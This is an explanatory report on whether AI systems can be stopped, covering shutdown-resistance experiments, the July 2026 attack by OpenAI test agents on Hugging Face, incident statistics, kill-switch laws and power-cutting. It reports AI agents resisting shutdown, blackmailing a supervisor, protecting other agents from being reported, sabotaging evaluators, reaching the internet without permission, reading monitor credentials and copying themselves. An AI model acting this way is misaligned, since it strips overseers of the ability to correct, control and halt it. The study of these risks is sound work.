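Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models did this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that "something resembling AI solidarity" might be the cause. However, agents in *SurvAIval* resisted a cost cut more often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 per cent of runs) than when it would remove the agent itself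 (51 per cent), so some of what looks like loyalty to another AI may be reluctance to remove anything useful.

Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that covert resistance to shutdown dropped to almost nothing when the instructions did not stress how important the goal was, and that businesses seldom stress this. Song said her team's instructions did not stress it either. If so, removing that emphasis may stop an agent from protecting itself but not from protecting other agents. Protecting other agents is a serious problem for supervision because companies increasingly use one agent to check another. These results suggest that the checking agent may not report a fault if it expects the report to get the other agent shut down.

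### Models that suspect a test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial situations, and models often suspect that they are being tested. This can make them behave better or worse than they would in real use.

In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It did so in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was being evaluated. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, such a large gap suggests that a model that recognises tests could look much safer than it is.

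*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates this experiment and an earlier one on resistance to retraining as weak evidence of self-preservation. In the blackmail scenario, the model could keep pursuing its goal only by acting harmfully, so it may have been solving the problem it was given rather than trying to preserve itself.

In the maths test, models may have resisted shutdown more often because they interpreted the shutdown message as a puzzle to be solved by getting past it. In 33 per cent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge. It failed to comply less often when asked in advance to allow shutdown, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of those failures.

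*SurvAIval* found that telling agents they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only slightly, from 68 to 60 per cent. The researchers saved the reasoning of three models, two of which called almost every run a test and still protected themselves.

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. The failure rate on SWE-chat was between the rates on the other two, so the more realistic test did not reveal much hidden resistance. But the stop order itself made the SWE-chat transcripts look much more like tests. Before it arrived, the judges' average was only 0.43.

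Recognising tests affects models' choices more often as models improve. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts from its safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43 per cent of them, it found signs that the model recognised a test and that this affected a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Unless researchers estimate its effect, they can't use a low rate of resistance in a test to estimate the rate in real use.

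### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a trained model to a particular purpose, can change how the model responds to shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. That study used questionnaires, so it measured what models wrote about shutdown, not what they did when someone tried to stop them.

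Training data can make a model resist shutdown even when the data has no obvious connection to shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that would give a model an unexpected habit. The search found 6,575 such sets for eight habits, including resisting shutdown. Many of the sets also worked on models of other sizes and from other developers. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from the sets and tried to predict a habit the data would cause were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a leading language model.

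Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for these sets, so the number they found doesn't show how often normal training data has such effects. They also judged written answers rather than attempts to interfere with a real shutdown. But their results give companies a reason not to assume that a model still accepts shutdown after further training. If the company in the earlier example fine-tuned its invoice agent on old letters to suppliers, the clerk would need to repeat her shutdown tests on the new version, even if nothing in the letters seemed related to stopping.

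## Can people recognise the need to stop an AI in time?

An AI agent that obeys every stop order keeps working until somebody gives one. How much it does before then depends on how fast it works and how long people take to notice a problem, judge it and act.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the invoice agent takes 50 actions a minute, counting every email it opens and every record it changes. The clerk notices something odd after 4 minutes, spends 5 minutes deciding whether it is serious, and needs 1 minute to halt the agent. By then it has taken 50 × (4 + 5 + 1) = 500 actions. If one action in 25 is a payment, 20 payments have gone out.

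A faster switch would help only a little. If the clerk could halt the agent instantly, she would prevent 50 of the 500 actions, whereas halving the time she spends judging would prevent 125. If the trouble starts at midnight and nobody looks until eight, the agent takes 24,000 actions before anyone notices. The count is only a rough guide to the damage, since most actions may be harmless and a single one may be a payment the company can't recover.

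### The button at Davis station

People can also see a danger plainly and still not stop it. In February 2026, two riders tried to help the man trapped in the escalator at Davis station, near Boston, by tugging at him for a moment before walking on. No rider reached for the marked stop button, and it took about twenty minutes for anyone to call for help.

Perez asks four questions about any stop, and the answers differ between kinds of system. The questions concern what he calls technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing, in the order of the columns below.

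| | What people can halt | Who may halt it | What justifies a halt | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A danger anyone can see | Everyone's |
| Chemical plant | The process, in a set order | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Readings beyond a set limit | Certified experts' and officials' |
| Railway | One train, with effects on others | Passengers raise an alarm; drivers and controllers respond | Conditions listed in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
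| AI agent | Parts of the system, at several sites | Developer, customer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Split between developer, customer and user |

At Davis station, the answers to all four questions favoured a stop, but the riders didn't use the button. The questions are therefore more useful for explaining why a stop is impossible or illegitimate than for predicting whether somebody will use one.

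After the man's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time somebody used the stop within about two minutes. One rescue can't show that the campaign worked, and the first accident may have been unusual, because research that Perez cites found that at least one bystander steps in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Still, people responded very differently to two accidents on the same machine.

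### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had two chances to act before July 2026, when about 700 of its test agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call saw no need to stop the test.

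The rest of the chronology comes from the two companies. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers the attack, and a technical report OpenAI published in August covers the response.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff examine an alert and let the test continue |
| 9–13 July | The agents take about 17,600 recorded actions |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source |
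| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
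| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its detection system uses language models to sort security signals, and a pattern across several signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then removed the attacker from their systems, replaced the stolen credentials and used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. The reconstruction took hours instead of days. It would have started sooner, but staff first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

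The recorded actions span about 108 hours, an average of fewer than three a minute. The agents probably worked in bursts, but this average is far lower than the 50 a minute in the example. At the average rate, the agents would have taken about 27 actions during a ten-minute response. Most of the delay arose because people and monitoring systems had not yet detected what was happening. The agents spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

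OpenAI took longer to recognise its own part. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the August report, the alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face at the time. They made the connection a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. That was a week after the last recorded action in the attack and 23 days after the on-call staff had let the test continue.

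OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because the agents were there to be tested on hacking. Such a test is likely to set off security alerts even when it goes as planned, so an alert is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Staff had an alert and the power to act on it, but they apparently had no rule for telling dangerous alerts from expected ones.

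Axios reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. An agent that used such credentials to alter the sensor data could keep people from realising that they need to decide whether to stop it.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

To find out how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by a fixed procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

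Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80 per cent of the total. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered a halt 58 times and courts did so 41 times. Platforms or cloud providers cut off access 34 times. A technical stop built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, was used in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but somebody would first have had to create the technology or the legal authority for it. Neither model's answers led to a single case in which a stop was impossible in principle. What was missing in the 632 depended on the kind of harm and on how independently the system acted:

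| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% | 8% |
| Harm to society | 90% | 10% |
| Harm through information | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 20% | 80% |
| System that does not act as an agent | 87% | 13% |
| System that assists a person | 58% | 42% |
| Agent | 14% | 86% |

The last row is based on 35 incidents. In 30 of them the technology was missing, and those involved 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, so the figures are weak evidence about software agents such as one that pays invoices. Somebody or something stopped agents in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for systems that do not act as agents, perhaps because people are warier of machines that act by themselves or because those machines pose greater risks.

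The 340 unused stops are the closest parallel to Davis station. In some cases nobody may have noticed the harm, and in others somebody may have noticed and held back. The study's categories don't separate the two, so it is better evidence that people seldom stop harmful systems than that they fail to recognise the need.

The 80 per cent figure is also based on a catalogue of things that went wrong, and if a clerk stops an agent before it does any damage, nobody is likely to report it. It is also hard to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. When a shopping centre docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child, Perez did not count it as a stop, because the harm was already complete. But he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

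Using language models as coders adds its own uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but most incidents had the same answer, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 here, which implies that the models would have agreed by chance in about 63 per cent of cases. On whether a stop was feasible, they agreed in 60 per cent of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed, he changed the answer in five.

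The split between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest result. It has no agreement figure, and it depends on a decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. The finding that most incidents had no stop is firmer, because the rules favoured counting a stop when a case was too close to call. The opposite choice would have raised the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 per cent.

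### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Assigning someone to watch a company's AI agents may not be enough, because people's attention fades when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. People also tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, and sometimes override it when it is right.

The clerk's inattention may even be reasonable. If one payment in 10,000 is wrong and checking each takes a minute, she would spend about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, for every error she found. After a few weeks without finding any, most people would start to skim. In experiments that Perez describes, AI models tried to sabotage the work of the people evaluating them. The evaluators' growing trust and fading attention contributed about as much to the models' success as the models' skill did.

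Alarms don't solve the problem if people have learned to explain them away. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators blamed a familiar fault involving condensed liquid in the pipes, but the real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The on-call staff at OpenAI may have made a similar mistake, since they too received a genuine warning in a setting where such warnings had an ordinary explanation.

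Training and a clear rule may not be enough either. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, the rules require the pilot to break off the landing and try again. According to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of cases. These are alert professionals whose own lives are at stake. Most unstable approaches presumably end in a safe landing, so pilots learn from experience that they can carry on. A clerk who lets a strange payment through and hears no complaint similarly learns that such payments can be let through.

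Some warnings come too late for even an attentive person to act on. An agent can drift into a violation through a series of steps that each look sensible. In one study of such drift, a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If the agent takes 50 steps a minute, that leaves a person less than five seconds on average to stop it.

In a study that Perez cites, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that the policies make the algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. This is a fair criticism of policies that only put a person in front of a screen, but it is less convincing against the arrangement at Hugging Face, where software sorted the signals and people decided how to respond.

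### When stopping costs too much

Someone who notices a problem still has to decide whether to stop the AI, which depends on what stopping it would cost. Suppose the clerk suspects that the agent is misdirecting payments. If she is right, stopping it now would save the €50,000 that the company would otherwise lose by evening. If staff can still pay suppliers by hand, stopping the agent costs €2,000 in overtime. She should then stop it if she thinks the chance of a real problem is above 4 per cent (2,000/50,000).

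A year later the company has dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work. Stopping the agent would now cost €30,000 in missed deadlines and stalled deliveries, so the threshold for stopping it rises to 60 per cent. The agent and the switch are unchanged, but the clerk needs far stronger evidence to justify using the switch, and the agent keeps working while she gathers it. If a stop would cost more than €50,000, she should leave the agent on even when she is certain that something is wrong.

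Dependence can build up in this way without anyone deciding to give up control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegating work to AI does not by itself take power away from people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger is that people lose these gradually. The clerk keeps the right to decide throughout, but it is of little use to her once nobody can replace the agent.

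The harm could be much greater for a whole country. Perez imagines an agent that manages a power grid and diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and people have nothing to drink during the several days it takes for capacity to return. The scenario is imagined, but such plants are vulnerable. In September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. In the clerk's case, keeping two people who can pay the most urgent suppliers would lower the threshold again. But they would have to practise, and the company would pay them for work that the agent does more cheaply.

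### Automatic triggers, gradual stops and rehearsal

If people are too slow to notice a problem, an automatic system can detect it instead. In a chemical plant, sensors trigger a shutdown when a measurement crosses a limit. The company could have a separate program suspend payments whenever a supplier is about to receive the same amount twice in a week. A program that reacts within a second lets through at most one action, compared with 500 for the clerk.

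Real problems are rare, so most halts may be false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, of which 10 go wrong. A monitor catches nine of those but also halts 1 per cent of the others by mistake. That makes nine justified halts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent are justified. Staff who spend the day restarting tasks that were working properly will probably start to restart the faulty ones too, as the operators at La Porte explained away their alarms. Raising the threshold for halting a task reduces the false halts, but the monitor then misses more of the real problems.

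Attackers can also target an automatic trigger. In 2017, investigators at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia discovered malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Those attackers were people, but an AI agent that can write software and access the trigger could do the same.

Gradual stops make mistakes less harmful. An escalator can slow gently for a routine stop, which avoids the falls that an emergency stop may cause. For an AI agent, Perez suggests delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the bank in the first example held every payment for 15 minutes, the clerk, who responds in ten, could cancel all 20 payments. The delay would be harmful in other work, such as ordering blood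 for a hospital.

A gradual response can also look like no response. On the London Underground, pulling the alarm between stations alerts the driver but does not apply the brakes, because passengers are usually safer at the next platform. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no sign that anyone had received it and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a clerk who orders an agent to wind down but sees it still sending messages might shut it off halfway through a transfer, unless the system confirms that it received her order.

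Rehearsed rules can shorten the time people spend deciding whether to stop. British railways once placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn drivers of a stalled train ahead. A driver who heard one go off had to stop without deliberating and then proceed with caution, and under the 1898 rule book he had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. If the clerk had a rule to halt the agent whenever she saw two identical payments, she would skip her five minutes of deliberation and the agent would take 250 actions instead of 500. Such rules also cause more needless stops, and people can abuse a stop that is easy to order. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

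Rules can also fail in situations their authors did not foresee. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators in Canada and the United States responded with rules on securing stopped trains.

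## Can authorities stop an AI system that its operator cannot or will not stop?

A company may refuse to stop its AI system because it disputes the danger or would lose money, or it may no longer be able to. An outsider such as a regulator, court, cloud provider or electricity company then has to act. In June 2026 the US government got two AI models switched off worldwide within hours, but only because their operator obeyed. Few laws give authorities power over a running system whose operator doesn't obey, and physical measures, such as cutting off the electricity, work only in narrow circumstances.

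### Stop buttons in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not qualify. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to 16 months.

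The company that builds a high-risk system must supply a stop button, and the company that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it. As Perez points out, the Act doesn't say who may order a halt or on what evidence, and it doesn't define a safe state. It also gives public authorities no power over the stop button. A company using a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions, but the company makes that judgement itself.

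European authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI system from the market or recall it, and a recall can include disabling the system. The European Commission can demand the same for a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are designed for products that break the rules or prove unsafe on inspection, and they take days or weeks to use.

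South Korea comes closer to a public emergency stop. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build such a shutdown, so an agency could order a company to activate one it was never required to build. The Act also doesn't name a lead agency. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to make the shutdown work.

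Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Seven have binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU's AI Act, both Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the European act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act apply to a system in operation. The others require suspending a service or ending somebody's right to use it. In California, for example, if a provider learns that a customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

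Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order them to suspend or recall it. But none of the seven fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart.

The survey covers only rules written for AI, so it understates what governments can do. Courts and agencies ordered many of the stops in Perez's study of incidents, often under general laws. Those laws work best after harm is visible and someone has had time to build a case. Company policies don't make up for this limitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks under which they would delay or withhold a dangerous model, but none provides for halting a model already running.

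### American proposals

California's legislature passed a broader requirement in 2024 in a bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Developers of the largest models would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every modified version they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability in some circumstances. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

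The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by early October.

The bill would require the companies it covers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown order, concealment from a monitor, and a loss of control. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it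 had obeyed the order, which the government would verify.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and that offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule. As written, they would exclude a small firm with a dangerous agent, and perhaps a large company with a powerful unreleased model. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and continued outside it, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have applied.

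The penalties might not be enough to make an unwilling company comply. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $50 billion a year from a model, it would take in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine could cost less than shutting the model down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take time.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced two more bills in September 2026, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Emergency Button Act. The first would have the US standards agency develop guidelines for controlling agents. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month.

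### Ninety minutes to withdraw a model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies could use, but it had filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, US officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

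At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

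Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the reason for the order. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's filters, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

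The order's legal basis was also in doubt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government never published the order. The security website War on the Rocks reports that officials cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and rules that treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. The law is unsettled on whether those rules apply when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country.

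A user might still learn to imitate the model from its answers. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the rules don't count sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of imitating a model shouldn't count either. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, calling its legal authority plausible and the facts murky. He suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to develop a restricted item, but the order did not mention individual answers. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on the grounds that no law authorised the order.

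Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government checked the fix. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide release on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of restart, in which the operator must first show that it has fixed the problem.

The episode shows that a government can have a widely used AI service switched off in an evening. The shutdown was fast because one company controlled access to the models and chose to obey. Nobody had to find the models, enter a building or persuade a judge, and the models weren't trying to stay on. The government was worried about what users might do with them. The case therefore offers little evidence about whether a government could stop a system whose operator refuses to shut it down, and none about whether it could stop a system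 that has escaped its operator.

It also shows how an order can reach too far when officials have to use a law written for something else. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order targeted foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool immediately available. The order cut off everyone, including Americans, whom it did not mention, while an order meant to fix a flaw in the filters could have suspended only hacking-related requests.

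### Six places to stop an agent

Fable 5 was easy to withdraw because a single company could block all access to it, but an agent that is already running depends on several companies. Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt such an agent, but none of them stops everything.

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
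| The agent's access to tools | Company using the agent | Attempts through another tool or route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The agent's program and the requests it has already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips that someone already owns |
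| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

No rule in the survey covers an agent's servers, processors or power supply. The order of the shutdown steps also matters, because cutting the power suddenly can destroy records that investigators need.

Authorities can sometimes stop the harm without stopping the agent. If the invoice agent's operator refused to act, a court could order the bank to freeze the account, and the payments would end no matter where the agent was running. Hugging Face similarly shut the intruders out of its own systems before anyone knew who was running them. This works when the harm has to pass through an organisation that will cooperate, but it works poorly when an agent attacks hundreds of organisations, because each has to shut the agent out separately.

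### Cutting the power

If nobody can stop the software, authorities might try to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly.

One paper describes six increasingly drastic responses to a rogue AI system. People first have to notice the problem. The developer or cloud provider can then disconnect the system and cancel the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. If that fails, the developer can shut down the model, or the data centre's operator can shut down the site. Authorities can also compel network companies to disconnect the site. Cutting the site off from the electricity grid comes last because it is the least precise option and does the most collateral damage.

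Colgan and colleagues give an example of when this might be useful. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. The model's developer has no control over the firm's version, and the agent feeds the firm false records that show nothing wrong.

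The system in this case is moderately dangerous and runs on identifiable machines. In a much worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and with a less capable system they probably wouldn't need to cut the power. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little here, because the firm is probably too small for the bill to cover and the developer has no way to stop the agent.

The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. For example, authorities might not know where the agent is running, the site might have backup power, or it might be unclear which laws and institutions apply. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be at any of many small, inconspicuous sites.

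Backup power can keep an AI system running after authorities cut off its data centre's grid electricity. In two recent events, it kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. *Data Centers and Outages* (Gottlieb) reports that data centres served by an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, used backup power for several days after a fire there in the summer of 2025. In three days, an agent that takes 50 actions a minute would take 216,000.

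Some new data centres won't depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one research firm is tracking 12 projects whose main electricity supply will be on site, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. A small off-grid site in Virginia switched to diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026. To stop such a site, someone would have to go there or cut off its fuel.

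If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route to a shutdown. A judge could overrule a data centre that refused to turn off the machines, and the staff could then switch off the right ones without affecting other customers. But a court order takes time and requires evidence. In the hacking example, the firm's records would show nothing wrong, so the authorities would have to build their case from what the victims had seen. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

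### Copies, restarts and downloadable weights

Shutting down an AI system in one place may not stop it. Server software commonly restarts programs that crash, because companies want their services to survive faults. If someone ends an agent's program without turning off this feature, it may be running again within seconds. A backup site may also take over when the first one goes offline. These features weren't designed to resist a shutdown, but they can have that effect.

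Copies are a bigger problem, even for an operator that wants to stop its system. Six days after OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face attack, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI was searching its own computers and had full authority over them. No outside regulator would have that authority.

Whether anyone can withdraw a model depends largely on who has its weights. Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights and sold access to the model, so it could cut everyone off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that ability, since anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model. SB 1047 therefore covered only the versions that the developer still controlled. An authority could make the developer remove the download and order known users to stop, but it couldn't reach copies it didn't know about.

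There is less evidence that AI systems can spread by themselves. Models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. These attempts don't show that a copy could survive for long, because it would need computing power that somebody else was paying for. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, but they exclude such agents from their analysis. They add that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order.

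To stop a system that spreads, authorities must shut down copies faster than it makes new ones. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each copy that survives the day starts one more. If the authorities find and stop half of them every day, the number stays at 100. If they stop only 40 per cent, the number grows by a fifth each day and passes 600 after ten days. If they stop 60 per cent, it shrinks by a fifth each day and takes about three weeks to fall to one. A single raid that stops 90 per cent of the copies delays the spread by just over three days if the survivors then double daily.

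In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considered the worst case, an AI system that has spread around the world. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop it reliably. Shutting down the internet could slow it, but would severely disrupt society and probably wouldn't be fully effective, because the network is spread out and has many alternative routes. Specialised AI programs that hunt for the rogue system would be more precise, but they remain speculative and people might lose control of them too.

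### When the stop does the harm

Stopping an AI system can hurt people who had nothing to do with the problem. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the order gave them no time to prepare. McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt daily operations around the world.

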